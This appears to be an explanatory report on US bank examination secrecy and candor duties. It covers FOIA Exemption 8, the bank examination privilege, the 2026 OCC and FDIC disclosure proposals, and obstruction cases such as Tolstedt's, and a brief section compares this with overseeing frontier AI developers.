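# Confidential supervisory information and candor: what firms tell government examiners, private auditors and AI overseers

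## What is confidential supervisory information, and why do examiners depend on candor?

Confidential supervisory information (CSI) consists of the examination reports, ratings, supervisory letters and related records that a bank regulator treats as secret, even when the bank holds a copy. In the United States, four federal agencies produce most of it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Federal Reserve divide the state-chartered banks between them, and the National Credit Union Administration supervises credit unions. Together they rate more than 8,500 institutions, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026), and do not publish the ratings.

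The examiners who do the grading are government officials who inspect a regulated firm from the inside and can require changes. ("Supervisor" can mean the official or the agency.) Their work overlaps with enforcing rules but goes further. *Bank Supervision* (Hirtle and Kovner, 2020), a review of the economic research, distinguishes information that rules can handle from information that examiners have to find out. A rule can set a minimum for a bank's capital, because anyone with the figures can check whether the bank meets it. Examiners have to find out whether the bank manages its risks well, which is "soft" information that takes effort to obtain and judgment to assess.

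Examiners care so much about candor because much of that soft information is in the bank's internal papers or known to its staff. A candid bank answers questions truthfully, and it also promptly tells its supervisor unfavorable things the supervisor did not know to ask about, without making them sound better than they are.

### One examination, from the first call to the report

Picture a state-chartered bank with $2 billion in assets, under the FDIC's supervision. Its examiners work from the FDIC's *Basic Examination Concepts and Guidelines* (2025), a chapter of the agency's examination manual. The bank must undergo a full onsite examination every 12 months, or every 18 if it is well capitalized and well rated, has not recently changed hands and is under no enforcement order. (Banks with $3 billion or more do not get the longer interval.)

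At least 90 days before an examination starts, an FDIC supervisor calls the bank's management to tell them about it. The FDIC reserves surprise visits for cases such as problem banks or banks whose condition seems to be worsening fast, and a regional director must approve them. After the call, the agency sends "profile scripts", which help its staff fit the document request list to the bank's business and risks. The bank sends back its policies, strategic plan, board minutes, financial data, and audit reports with management's responses. Examiners try to read as much of this as they can before they arrive at the bank.

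Banks also get advance notice of interviews. In its consumer compliance examinations, which run on a separate cycle, the FDIC (2024) gives the bank the questions early so that managers can prepare and invite the right people to a meeting several weeks before the examination begins.

During the examination, examiners discuss loans with the bank's officers, review problems from the last visit, and test transactions. Near the end, the examiner-in-charge discusses the recommended ratings with senior management, and sometimes with the board, and explains that they are tentative until the regional director approves them. An exit meeting follows. If the bank's overall rating has newly fallen to 3 or worse on a five-point scale, its chief executive gets a letter at or before that meeting. The letter tells the bank to get the regional director's non-objection before any transaction that would materially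 change its balance sheet, so a bad examination can restrict the bank before the report is finished.

The examination report is a formal document for the bank's board. For national banks, the OCC's *Bank Supervision Process* (2018) requires it to include the examiners' conclusions, a risk assessment, a page for the directors to sign and, if there are any matters requiring attention, a section on them. Banks and examiners also talk between examinations. Around the midpoint, FDIC staff contact well-rated banks to ask about new products, changes in key personnel and anything else that may interest a regulator, including significant audit or security incidents.

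The FDIC spreads the full examination of larger, more complex or riskier institutions over the whole year, with a designated examiner-in-charge, a series of targeted reviews, a supervisory letter after each review, and a final report combining the findings. Supervisors also keep offices inside the headquarters of large banks. Part of the reason for this close supervision is the banks' size, and part is how quickly their business can change. Tarullo (2022), a former Federal Reserve governor, points out in *Bank Supervision and Administrative Law* that a bank's main raw material is money, which it can move into a new line of lending or investment much faster than a manufacturer can retool a factory. The findings of an annual examination of a very large bank would soon be out of date.

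### The rating and the list of repairs

The grade at the end is the CAMELS rating, after the initials of its six components:

- capital adequacy, the cushion against losses
- asset quality, chiefly whether borrowers will repay
- management
- earnings
- liquidity, the ability to meet withdrawals and other payments
- sensitivity to market risk, such as a change in interest rates

Examiners score each component from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and then give the bank a composite score on the same scale. They set the composite by judgment rather than by averaging, so one component can weigh more than the rest. Management had the most influence on the composite, particularly in recent years, according to an analysis of ratings from 2000 to 2025. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which recommends common examination standards to the agencies, reported the analysis in a notice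 in the Federal Register (2026).

A downgrade in these scores can limit a bank's freedom to enter new activities or buy other banks, and the FFIEC's notice cites research in which downgraded banks later had substantially lower loan growth. A bank that tells its examiner bad news may therefore be giving evidence for its own downgrade.

On December 4, 2026, the FFIEC (2026) announced its first comprehensive revision of CAMELS in 30 years, which keeps the basic structure but ties scores more closely to risks that could materially affect a bank's finances. The agencies still have to adopt it. OCC examiners will use the old version until the OCC adopts the new one, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026). The FFIEC's May draft would have ended the "special consideration" that examiners give to management. It would also have removed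 responsiveness to auditors and supervisors from the factors behind the management score. That factor is one of the few places where a bank's attitude to its examiners counts directly.

Along with the rating, the bank may get a list of matters requiring attention (MRAs), which are confidential findings of problems the bank must fix. If it does not fix them, the supervisor can escalate to a public enforcement action, a fine or a limit on growth, as Hirtle and Kovner describe.

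The OCC and FDIC raised the threshold for an MRA this year. Their rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), tells examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. It took effect on November 2, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). Under the proposed test, which the agencies finalized with some modifications, examiners can issue an MRA for an imprudent practice that could reasonably be expected to do material harm to the bank's finances or to the deposit insurance fund, or that has already harmed the bank. They can also issue one for an actual violation of banking law. For lesser weaknesses, an examiner can offer a "supervisory observation", which the agencies may not treat like an MRA. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable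 standards through guidance, according to Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). The FDIC is also retiring its label "Matters Requiring Board Attention" and will redesignate or close the outstanding ones, according to Consumer Finance Monitor.

As a side effect, banks may find it less risky to admit to a sloppy procedure, since the admission is less likely to lead to an order. It is unclear, though, whether examiners will still ask about such procedures.

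### Why the examiner depends on the bank

Formally, examiners hardly need a bank's goodwill. Federal Reserve examiners may review all of a supervised bank's books and records, and the FDIC insists on access to every record and employee. If an executive won't cooperate, the examiner can call in the regional office.

An examiner's right to see every file is of limited use if the examiner doesn't know where to look. Suppose a bank has been making new loans to a struggling property developer so that the developer can keep up payments on the old ones. The old loan files show a borrower who always pays on time. To find the problem, the examiner would have to pick those files, doubt them, and connect them to the new loans, whereas the lending officer could explain the arrangement in a minute.

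Examiners also rely on the bank to gather the documents and on its managers to explain them. Most of the documents are records the bank wrote about itself, such as its audits, risk reports and minutes. The FDIC tells examiners, where appropriate, to test the work of a bank's audit and control staff instead of repeating it. Once examiners have verified that the bank's risk management is sound, they can often base their conclusions on its internal reports. This is sensible, since no agency could redo the work of a bank's whole control staff every year, but it means that a flaw in those reports can carry over into the examiners' conclusions. Prescott and Slivinski (2009) write in *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure* that a supervisor cannot see everything that goes on in a bank, so it necessarily depends on what the bank provides.

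Examiners do not depend entirely on what a bank tells them. They sample transactions, run statistical models on the bank's filings, and sometimes read its outside auditor's working papers. They also get anonymous tips and hear from other regulators when another bank's examiners have marked down a loan. Hirtle and Kovner cite a 1998 study by Allen Berger and Sally Davies, who found that examinations turn up new information about a bank's condition, especially at weaker banks. So examiners can learn things that a bank has not put in its public accounts. The finding does not show how much of the new information the banks volunteered and how much the examiners found on their own.

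### Three protections under one name

"Confidentiality" in bank supervision covers three separate arrangements, which an example helps distinguish. Suppose a credit officer writes a memo warning that the bank's office-building loans are going bad. An examiner reads the memo, agrees with it, and marks down asset quality in the report.

A federal criminal statute forbids examiners to disclose the results of an examination (Tahyar, 2018, *Are Banking Regulators Special?*). However, the Comptroller may publish a national bank's examination report if the bank's response is unsatisfactory.

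The bank may not reveal the report or its own rating either, except in very limited circumstances or with its regulator's written consent. Tahyar, a banking lawyer and a critic of the secrecy, argues that no federal statute explicitly imposes this silence on banks. The agencies claim the report as their own property, under a regulation from the late 1960s that rests on a general law about government property. Prescott and Slivinski offer an economic reason for requiring silence from the bank as well as the agency. Well-rated banks would otherwise advertise their ratings, and outsiders would infer that the banks that said nothing had worse ones.

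The bank, by contrast, wrote the memo for its own purposes, and worries that handing it to the government could put it within reach of a journalist or a plaintiff's lawyer. Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold records related to examinations, and a court-made bank examination privilege protects examiners' opinions in lawsuits. Neither makes the original in the bank's files secret. A credit officer deciding whether to mention the memo has reason to think about all three arrangements, because the memo and the verdict it leads to could each do damage.

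### Runs and candor

Secret bank examinations are older than most of the rules that examiners now enforce. States sent examiners to check that banks were complying with their charters, and the federal government did the same after the National Bank Act of 1864. According to Tahyar, the traditional examiner reviewed the loans and liabilities and confirmed that the cash was in the vault. Panics were frequent and a rumor could set off a run on a bank, so examiners worked in secret, and spreading false rumors about a bank became a crime.

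The fear of runs is still a serious reason for secrecy. Outsiders find it hard to judge the quality of a bank's loans, and depositors know this. As Tarullo explains, they may rationally withdraw their money at a hint of trouble, and the withdrawals can cripple the bank. Deposit insurance calms the customers it covers, but Silicon Valley Bank still failed in March 2023 as uninsured depositors pulled out.

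Candor is the other classic reason for secrecy. It probably explains less of the early history, since counting the cash in a vault takes little cooperation from the banker, but it became more important as examiners turned from checking assets to judging how a bank is run. Prescott and Slivinski argue that a bank that gives its supervisor bad news already has to deal with the supervisor's response. If the supervisor publishes the news, the bank also has to deal with the market's response, so a weak bank will be reluctant to talk when the supervisor most needs to hear from it. Secrecy removes the market's response, but the supervisor can still downgrade the bank or issue an MRA. Even if the argument is right, then, secrecy only makes a bank more willing to talk.

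The need for candor can also lead regulators to disclose more. When the agencies first devised CAMELS ratings, they did not show them even to the bank's own management. The FDIC now discloses them to managers and directors, saying this allows a more open and complete discussion of the findings.

Candor is the only one of the two reasons for secrecy that applies easily outside banking. Most companies have no depositors who can all demand their money back at once. A bad inspection report may drive away customers or investors, but it will rarely destroy a sound business within days. If secrecy is worth having for these companies, it is mainly because it makes them more forthcoming.

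### Access by contract, and the question about AI

Government examination is one way for outsiders to see inside a firm. The main alternative is contract-bounded access, which a private auditor or evaluator has only because the firm agreed to it, on terms that set what the outsider may see, keep and publish. The firm can refuse at the start, narrow the terms or decline to renew. If a firm withholds information, an examiner can invoke a statute, while a private evaluator can complain, walk away, or tell the public if the contract allows it. One advantage of contract-bounded access is that a firm may be more relaxed with an outsider that it invited and that cannot fine it.

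Overseers of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face a similar difficulty. Outsiders can use a model, but they cannot see its weights (the numbers set by training), its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs), reasoning traces that the developer does not show, the training data and methods, or the results of internal tests. They may also never hear of an incident that the developer kept to itself. An overseer of such a company would depend on candor at least as much as a bank examiner does. The question to settle is whether a developer would tell more to an official with a legal right to inspect and a legal duty of confidentiality, or to a private evaluator whose access the developer itself negotiated.

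## How does the law keep examination findings secret?

Several sources of law, rather than a single statute, keep American bank examinations secret. Congress addressed requests from the public, judges addressed lawsuits, and the agencies wrote rules restricting what the banks themselves may disclose. These protections differ in strength and leave gaps, so whether a banker's frank answer stays secret depends on who seeks it.

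### Requests from the public

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires federal agencies to release their records to anyone who asks, unless an exemption applies. Exemption 8 covers material "contained in or related to examination, operating, or condition reports" that a financial supervisor writes, commissions or uses. Courts have read those words broadly. In the notice proposing its new disclosure rules, the OCC (2026) cites a 2014 case in which the court extended the exemption to any document logically connected to such a report. An examiner's email asking about a loan and the bank's reply would probably both qualify.

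According to the OCC's notice, courts treat preventing bank runs as the exemption's main purpose and promoting banks' cooperation with their supervisors as a secondary one.

Exemption 8 allows an agency to withhold records but does not require it to. Since 2016, agencies have generally also had to foresee some harm from release before withholding records. In *Leopold v. Department of Justice* (2024), a dispute over an independent monitor's report on the bank HSBC, the federal appeals court in Washington sent the case back because the trial judge had not properly applied that test. But a requester cannot overcome the exemption by showing a pressing need for the records. FOIA applies only to the government's files, so a journalist cannot use it to demand anything from a bank.

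### Lawsuits and the examiner's opinion

A plaintiff has a stronger means of getting documents than a journalist does. In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit before trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other side and from outsiders. Exemption 8 does not apply in discovery, and Congress has never passed a statute that protects examination findings there. Federal judges created the bank examination privilege to do so. It took its modern form in a series of cases in the 1990s, which the banking lawyer Epstein recounts in *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn’t Work as Intended*.

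The leading case is *In re Subpoena Served Upon the Comptroller of the Currency* (1992), which grew out of a shareholder suit. The appeals court in Washington described supervision as a continuous and mostly informal exchange that requires bank managers to be forthcoming and examiners to be frank. The judges thought both would be less open if a plaintiff could later read their correspondence. They based this view on the nature of supervision rather than on evidence of how banks behave when they fear exposure.

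The privilege covers examiners' opinions, recommendations and deliberations, but not facts. Suppose an examiner writes that 12 of a bank's 40 office loans are more than 90 days late, and that management has been slow to admit the losses. A plaintiff can get the sentence about late payments, but the criticism of management is privileged. Facts are harder to separate from opinion when the choice of facts reveals the opinion, as in a list of the loans that worried the examiner. Courts can protect facts that they cannot separate from opinion.

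Even an opinion is protected only up to a point, because a judge can order its release for "good cause". Judges weigh five factors:

- how relevant the evidence is
- whether the plaintiff could get equivalent evidence elsewhere
- how serious the lawsuit and its issues are
- what part the government plays in the lawsuit
- whether disclosure would make government employees more timid in future

The last factor concerns the candor of officials. The list has no separate factor for banks' candor, although the 1992 court gave it as a reason for the privilege.

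The privilege belongs to the regulator, so a bank cannot assert it. If the regulator decides not to contest a request, the bank can rely only on any other objections it has.

In *In re Bankers Trust* (1995), an appeals court held that an agency cannot use a regulation to make a party disobey a court's discovery order. Procter & Gamble had sued Bankers Trust over losses on derivatives and wanted documents connected with the Federal Reserve's supervision of the bank. Federal Reserve rules required the bank to refuse. The court also held that the trial judge had to let the Federal Reserve intervene and argue for the privilege.

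The Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020), in the Code of Federal Regulations, still require anyone who receives a subpoena for CSI to notify the agency's general counsel and refuse to disclose the information. If a court then orders disclosure, the person must continue to refuse unless the court is federal and the Federal Reserve has had the chance to oppose the order. A state court could therefore order a bank to disclose information that the Federal Reserve requires it to withhold.

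### Papers that were already privileged

Lawyers' assessments of what has gone wrong are some of the most useful documents in a bank. The attorney-client privilege protects them, but a client who shows legal advice to an outsider usually loses the privilege against everybody. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question have rejected selective waiver, which would let a company give a document to the government and still withhold it from private plaintiffs. Banks therefore had a good reason to keep these assessments from examiners.

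In 2006 Congress passed a provision, 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), that lets a bank give a privileged document to its supervisor in the course of supervision and keep the privilege against everyone else. In Epstein's example, a bank that shares an email of legal advice with an examiner can still refuse to give it to an opponent in a later lawsuit.

Section 1828(x) preserves an existing privilege but does not create a new one. If a credit officer writes a blunt memo about bad loans without involving a lawyer, giving it to an examiner does not make it privileged. Still, the section fits the candor argument closely, because it removes a specific penalty for showing an examiner a privileged document.

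### What a bank may not reveal

Each agency makes exceptions to its rule that a bank must keep its own examination report secret. Under the Federal Reserve's rules, a bank can share confidential supervisory information with its own staff and the staff of affiliated companies for business purposes. It can also share this information with its lawyers and auditors when their work requires it, and with other contractors who need it and have agreed in writing to protect it. The bank has to keep a record of what it discloses to these other contractors.

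The OCC's exceptions are narrower and mainly cover a bank's own people, its lawyers and auditors, and some consultants. The FDIC is the strictest of the three. In its reform proposal, *Disclosure of Information* (2026), the FDIC acknowledges that a bank now needs prior approval for almost any disclosure to outsiders, and that the agency routinely approves many of these requests.

Senator Bill Hagerty (2026), in a letter urging the regulators to loosen their rules, complained that banks cannot freely share CSI with outside counsel, auditors or possible merger partners. His complaint about counsel and auditors applies mainly to the FDIC, since the other two agencies already have exceptions for them. Hagerty also objected that banks may not show CSI to the Secretary of the Treasury. Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in *Modernizing supervision and regulation*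 that banks that want to warn each other about a new kind of fraud may find that some of the data is CSI.

Whether a document counts as CSI can depend on who is holding it. The OCC gives the example of a business plan that a bank wrote for its own purposes. Under the OCC's proposed definition, the copy on the bank's computers would not be CSI, but the copy the bank gives the OCC for an examination would be. The Federal Reserve already draws much the same distinction, but it also treats any passage in a bank's document that would reveal CSI as CSI. If a credit officer writes a memo about failing office loans, the bank can show it to anyone. If she adds a paragraph reporting that the examiners agree with her, the bank has to remove that paragraph before sharing the memo.

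In practice, it is often hard to tell whether a document counts as confidential supervisory information. Well-run banks constantly produce internal papers that discuss regulatory or compliance problems. In its comparison of the proposals, *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026), the law firm Simpson Thacher doubts that either agency's wording settles how to treat such papers.

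### Is the report government property?

For half a century, the agencies have backed these rules with the threat of prosecution for theft. Gannon, Steele and Tahyar trace the origins of this threat in *For Meaningful Reform to Take Root, Regulators Must Exit the Shadows*. They usually disagree about bank policy, but they agree that the threat has no proper legal basis.

The claim that examination reports belong to the government goes back to at least 1943. Banks did not receive their reports until 1916, and then got only a summary, which may be why regulators thought of the reports as their own. In 1967, as FOIA took effect, the three agencies each issued rules declaring the examination report their property, without explaining why. In 1974 the OCC announced that unauthorized disclosure might bring penalties under 18 U.S.C. 641, which makes it a felony to steal a government record or "thing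 of value". The agencies later extended the property claim to everything that FOIA's Exemption 8 covers. On this theory, a banker who repeats an examiner's criticism at a trade conference might be committing a felony.

Three later cases make that theory hard to defend. *Kelly v. United States* (2020) concerned New Jersey officials who punished a local mayor by closing traffic lanes to the George Washington Bridge. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out their fraud convictions because, although they had abused their power to regulate traffic, they had not set out to take the government's money or property.

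In *United States v. Blaszczak*, a consultant obtained advance word of federal health insurance payment rates and passed it to hedge funds. The appeals court in New York upheld convictions in 2019, treating the confidential information as government property. After *Kelly*, the Justice Department took the position that the information was not property, and the court agreed in 2022.

In *United States v. Aytes*, the case closest to banking, an FDIC employee took copies of banks' "living wills", the plans for winding them up if they fail. According to Gannon and colleagues, the trial judge found that the FDIC had lost only the thumb drives that held the files, and after *Kelly* the prosecutors moved to dismiss the case.

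Gannon and colleagues conclude that CSI is not government property and that *Kelly* binds the agencies to say so. That is a little stronger than the cases support. *Kelly* interpreted the fraud statutes, not section 641. In its *Blaszczak* brief, which the OCC quotes, the Justice Department said only that confidential government information "typically" needs economic value in the government's hands to count as property under those statutes, and it called the section 641 analysis related but not necessarily identical. *Blaszczak* binds only federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. None of the defendants in the three cases was a banker who had disclosed his own bank's report. Even so, anyone prosecuting such a banker today would have to explain away the Justice Department's own recent arguments.

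The agencies could still enforce secrecy without section 641. Examiners who leak would face a separate criminal statute written for them. A bank that disclosed CSI without permission could face civil enforcement by its regulator, and trading on the information could break the securities laws, as the law firm Sidley notes in *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References*.

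### When state law decides

One weakness of the bank examination privilege is that it is common law, created by judges. Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence limits federal courts to applying such privileges in cases about federal law. Federal courts also hear many state-law disputes between parties from different states, and in those they apply state privilege law instead. Epstein found that courts follow this division even when it produces strange results, because the choice depends on the kind of lawsuit, regardless of whether a federal or a state official did the examining.

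*SBAV v. Porter Bancorp* (2015) shows how this can leave federal examination records unprotected. The plaintiff, suing in a federal court in Kentucky, asked for records of examinations by the FDIC and the Federal Reserve. Because the claims rested on state law, the judge applied Kentucky privilege law, found no privilege for bank examinations, and concluded that the records had no protection. The two agencies asked the judge to reconsider. The parties then settled, and the court vacated its ruling as moot. The decision is therefore not a precedent, but another judge could follow the same reasoning.

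In *Fisher v. Ocwen* (2015), a judge found good cause to release examination records that West Virginia law would have kept secret. The plaintiff had sued a mortgage company under the False Claims Act, a federal law that lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it, and he wanted the records from the state's financial regulator. The judge accepted that the people who wrote the records had expected them to stay secret, but still applied the weaker federal privilege. The company could not take back anything it had told its examiners in reliance on the state law.

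State laws vary widely. Delaware makes its supervisory information privileged and inadmissible in any civil action. A Washington State court can allow the use of the parts of an examination report that are relevant and unavailable elsewhere. Michigan's highest court held in 1934 that a law requiring examiners to keep secrets did not stop them from testifying in the state's courts.

Congress could fix this with a statute, as it has for suspicious activity reports, which banks file to alert the government to possible crimes by customers. A federal statute makes those reports confidential, and federal courts protect them in state-law cases as well. Congress has considered two similar measures for examinations but passed neither: a draft rule of evidence in the early 1970s that would have applied Exemption 8 in court, and a bill in the late 1990s that would have made CSI privileged by statute.

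Epstein concludes that banks cannot depend on the privilege. That is sound advice for a cautious bank, but it rests on a handful of trial-court rulings, one of them vacated, which are weak evidence of how great the danger is. Shareholders who accuse a bank of misleading them can also sue under federal securities law, where the privilege does apply.

### Who could get four documents

Suppose a state-chartered bank supervised by the FDIC has office-building loans that are going bad. It has given its examiners the loans' payment records and a memo from its lawyer about the risk of being sued. The examiners have sent back a critical letter and lowered the bank's rating to 3. A journalist, two kinds of plaintiff and a possible buyer now want to see the records, the memo, the letter and the rating.

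| | Journalist, by FOIA request to the FDIC | Investor suing under federal law | Investor suing in federal court under state law | Possible buyer of the bank, under today's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's memo | No. Exemption 8 covers the FDIC's copy | No. It is privileged, and section 1828(x) prevents a waiver | No, if state law makes it privileged. Section 1828(x) still prevents a waiver | The bank may show it, but risks losing the privilege |
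| Raw loan data | No, for the same reason | Yes, from the bank in discovery, with protection for customers' privacy | Yes, by the same route | Yes, from the bank, usually under a confidentiality agreement |
| Examiner's letter | No | The facts, yes. The opinions, only for good cause | Depends on the state. The *SBAV* judge would have allowed it | Only with the FDIC's approval |
| Rating | No | Only for good cause, since a rating is an opinion | Depends on the state, as with the letter | Only with the FDIC's approval |

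The loan data is the easiest of the four for a plaintiff to get, because examination secrecy does not cover the originals in the bank's files.

In a lawsuit, the law protects the examiner's candor better than the bank's, which is awkward for the candor argument. When a bank volunteers bad news, it mostly reports facts, such as late loans, a manager who hid them, or a control that failed. The privilege mainly protects the examiner's opinions. Some courts extend it to the bank's replies to those opinions, but it gives little protection to a plain admission of fact. Exemption 8 lets the agency keep the admission from the press if it chooses.

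The table also leaves out sharing within the government. Under the Federal Reserve's rules, its officials can pass CSI to other bank supervisors for supervisory purposes, and to the Attorney General in connection with fair-lending enforcement. Other agencies, including law enforcement, can apply in writing to the general counsel, but they must show an official need and promise confidentiality. What a bank tells its examiner can therefore lawfully reach other parts of the government.

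### The 2026 proposals

The FDIC and the OCC have both proposed letting banks share confidential supervisory information more freely. The FDIC published its proposal on June 30, 2026, and the OCC followed on August 5. Comments on both closed on October 5, after the FDIC extended its deadline in *Disclosure of Information; Extension of Comment Period* (2026). Neither agency appears to have issued a final rule as of early December, so the older restrictions still apply.

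Under the FDIC's proposal, a bank could share CSI for business purposes without asking first. It could give the information to affiliates without a special agreement, but lawyers, auditors, a majority shareholder, many service providers and certain possible merger partners would have to sign a confidentiality agreement that the FDIC could enforce in court. Where a bank would still need permission, the FDIC would decide whether there was "good cause", based on factors such as the recipient's intended use of the information and any risk to the bank's safety. This is the agency's own test, separate from the one judges use for the privilege.

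The OCC lists six kinds of recipient, including affiliates, service providers, candidates for senior executive jobs and possible merger partners. It would also let trade associations and nonprofits collect CSI, either to publish it in anonymous, combined form or to lobby for their members. Some of its conditions are stricter than the FDIC's. A service provider would have to be incorporated in the United States and accept the OCC's authority to examine it and take enforcement action against it. Simpson Thacher expects that condition to be controversial and thinks banks could find it harder to hire lawyers, consultants and auditors as a result.

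In the example above, the buyer would gain most. Under the FDIC's proposal, the bank could show the buyer the examiner's letter and the rating once the buyer had signed a confidentiality agreement and waived any claims against the FDIC. Without a signed merger agreement, the bank could share this information with only three potential buyers in five years. The OCC would allow a similar disclosure during good-faith negotiations, unless the bank had already shown CSI to three or more other candidates for the same deal. The OCC admits that buyers want this information so much that people are tempted to evade the current ban.

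The OCC would also drop the reference to section 641 from its rules, and says it would not expect to refer unauthorized disclosures to prosecutors except in extraordinary circumstances. It would claim confidential supervisory information as its property only while it holds the information or disclosure is still restricted.

Both agencies still treat candor as a reason for secrecy. The OCC accepts that loose disclosure would make banks "apprehensive about openly sharing information" with it. It would therefore allow only slightly wider disclosure, mostly at the bank's choice. That seems unlikely to make many banks stop sharing information with examiners. But the choice may be less free than it looks, because once buyers know that a bank is allowed to show them its rating, a refusal will make them suspicious (an instance of what economists call unraveling). The OCC has asked for comments on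 a related risk, that service providers might demand CSI as a condition of doing business.

In its plan, the OCC also argues that a bank could share CSI with a possible buyer without waiving the examination privilege, because the buyer and the OCC have a common interest in good supervision. Courts would have to agree. They have accepted similar arguments for other privileges, but judges created the examination privilege, and *Bankers Trust* suggests that they will not simply accept an agency's view of its scope.

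Both proposals would relax secrecy for records that are at least 25 years old. The OCC would generally stop using the exemptions to withhold them, unless it had good cause. It reasons that by then most of the people involved have left, and that release is very unlikely to discourage anyone from talking to an examiner. The FDIC would let banks themselves disclose CSI of that age.

The Federal Reserve already allows some of the sharing that the FDIC is only now proposing. In January 2026, Bowman told bankers that the Federal Reserve was reviewing how to define CSI and when banks could share it. She also warned them of criminal penalties for unauthorized disclosure, years after the Justice Department changed its position in *Blaszczak*. By August, the Federal Reserve had not made a matching proposal, though Simpson Thacher thought it might follow the other two agencies. Its existing rules, in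 which it claims all CSI as its property, remain in force.

### Britain and the European Union

British law relies much more on a single statute. Section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 forbids the financial regulators to disclose confidential information about a person's business or other affairs that they received in the course of their work. The same rule binds anyone who gets the information from them. Breaking it is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The regulator can disclose the information with the consent of the person who supplied it and, if different, the person it concerns. The government has also created exceptions, called "gateways", for purposes such as criminal investigations.

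Section 348 has almost the opposite emphasis to the American privilege. It protects what the firm told the regulator, including plain facts. Its wording does not cover an opinion the regulator formed itself, unless the opinion would reveal what the firm said. A British firm that admits a problem therefore gets direct protection for the admission, at least while the regulator holds the information. The firm also has a say in whether the regulator can release it, whereas an American bank can neither waive nor assert the examination privilege.

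EU law binds financial supervisors to professional secrecy, but not everything in their files is secret. In *Baumeister* (2018), an investor who had lost money in a German investment firm's fraud asked BaFin, the country's financial regulator, for its records on the firm. The EU's Court of Justice held that information in the file is confidential only if it is not already public and its release would probably harm the person who supplied it, a third party, or the working of the supervisory system.

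The court added a presumption that business secrets lose their protection after five years, unless the firm shows that they are still essential to its commercial position. The presumption does not cover information that is secret for other reasons, such as a supervisor's methods. *Baumeister* concerned investment firms rather than banks, but its five-year period is much shorter than the 25 years the OCC has in mind.

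## What must a firm tell its supervisor, and what happens if it hides something?

The bank in the earlier example kept a struggling property developer's old loans current by making new ones. Its lending officer could hide this from an examiner by refusing to hand over the files, or by handing them over with a note calling the developer a reliable payer. She could also answer every question correctly and leave out the new loans because nobody asked about them.

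American law requires banks to answer examiners and punishes people who mislead them, but banks must volunteer information only about particular events. British law adds a general duty to volunteer information. That duty is the hardest to enforce, because a firm that keeps quiet about a problem looks the same as a firm that has none.

### The power to ask

The OCC's examiners get their powers from 12 U.S.C. 481. They can examine "all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers and agents under oath. They can also examine affiliated companies as far as necessary to understand their dealings with the bank. If an affiliate refuses to give information, the OCC can fine the bank up to $5,000 a day, and the bank risks forfeiting its rights and franchises, in effect its charter. Neither penalty seems suited to routine use, because the fine is trivial for a large bank and forfeiture would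 destroy it.

Banks have some say in how examiners handle their most sensitive material. In July 2026 the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve issued a joint statement on material such as network diagrams and the detailed results of penetration tests, in which a bank has its own systems attacked to find weaknesses. Managers can flag what they consider highly sensitive, and the agencies then decide whether to take extra precautions, according to Orrick's *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of ‘highly sensitive’ exam materials* (2026). The agencies still have access to the material throughout the examination (Federal Reserve, 2026).

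Section 481 gives examiners the right to ask about anything, but it does not require a bank to volunteer information they have not asked for.

### Lying to an examiner, and leaving things out

Under 18 U.S.C. 1005, a bank employee who makes a false entry in the bank's books or reports in order to deceive an examiner faces up to 30 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Prosecutors must prove intent to deceive or defraud, so an honest mistake is not enough to convict.

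Under a separate law, 18 U.S.C. 1517, *Obstructing examination of financial institution* (2023), anyone who "corruptly obstructs" an examination faces up to five years in prison. The law does not require a false entry, and prosecutors have used it against someone who left out information.

Carrie Tolstedt ran Wells Fargo's retail bank while its staff opened millions of accounts that customers had not authorized. In 2015, the year before the scandal became public, she helped prepare a memo for the OCC. The charge against her rested on statistics missing from that memo, according to Banking Dive. These were the numbers of employees who had been fired or had resigned over the accounts, according to American Banker's *Ex-Wells Fargo executive Carrie Tolstedt shows up in court*.

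In 2023 Tolstedt agreed to plead guilty to one count of obstruction, according to the Justice Department's *Former Wells Fargo Executive Agrees to Plead Guilty to Obstructing Bank Examination*. She faced up to 16 months in prison. The judge instead gave her three years' probation, six months' home confinement and a $100,000 fine, according to Compliance Week's *Ex-Wells Fargo exec dodges prison for fake accounts role*. The OCC separately fined her $17 million and banned her from banking.

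Tolstedt's conviction does not come close to creating a duty to volunteer information. She was already giving the OCC an account of the problem, and the numbers missing from it made the problem look smaller. Prosecutors would have had a much harder case if nobody had asked for a memo and the bank had not sent one.

A bank can also be guilty of obstruction. In 2018 the California subsidiary of the Dutch bank Rabobank pleaded guilty to conspiring to obstruct the OCC by concealing weaknesses in its money-laundering controls. It admitted conspiring with several former executives who hid information during a 2012 examination, according to American Banker's *Rabobank’s AML problems result in huge fines*. The bank forfeited $368.7 million, but the Justice Department tied that sum to the illicit money that had passed through it. The criminal fine was only $500,000, the legal maximum.

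A bank deciding whether to hide a problem already expects to pay for it if it comes out, so a further fine of half a million dollars adds little to the risk of hiding it. The threat of prison may matter more to the individual managers who would have to hide it.

### What banks must report without being asked

American banks must report some events without being asked. If a computer incident seriously disrupts a bank's business, the bank must notify its regulator within 36 hours of determining that this has happened. In their July statement, the agencies promised to tell banks within 72 hours about material breaches of confidential supervisory information, unless the law prevents it. Pape (2026) points out in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* that nobody can enforce that promise, whereas the banks' deadline is in a binding rule.

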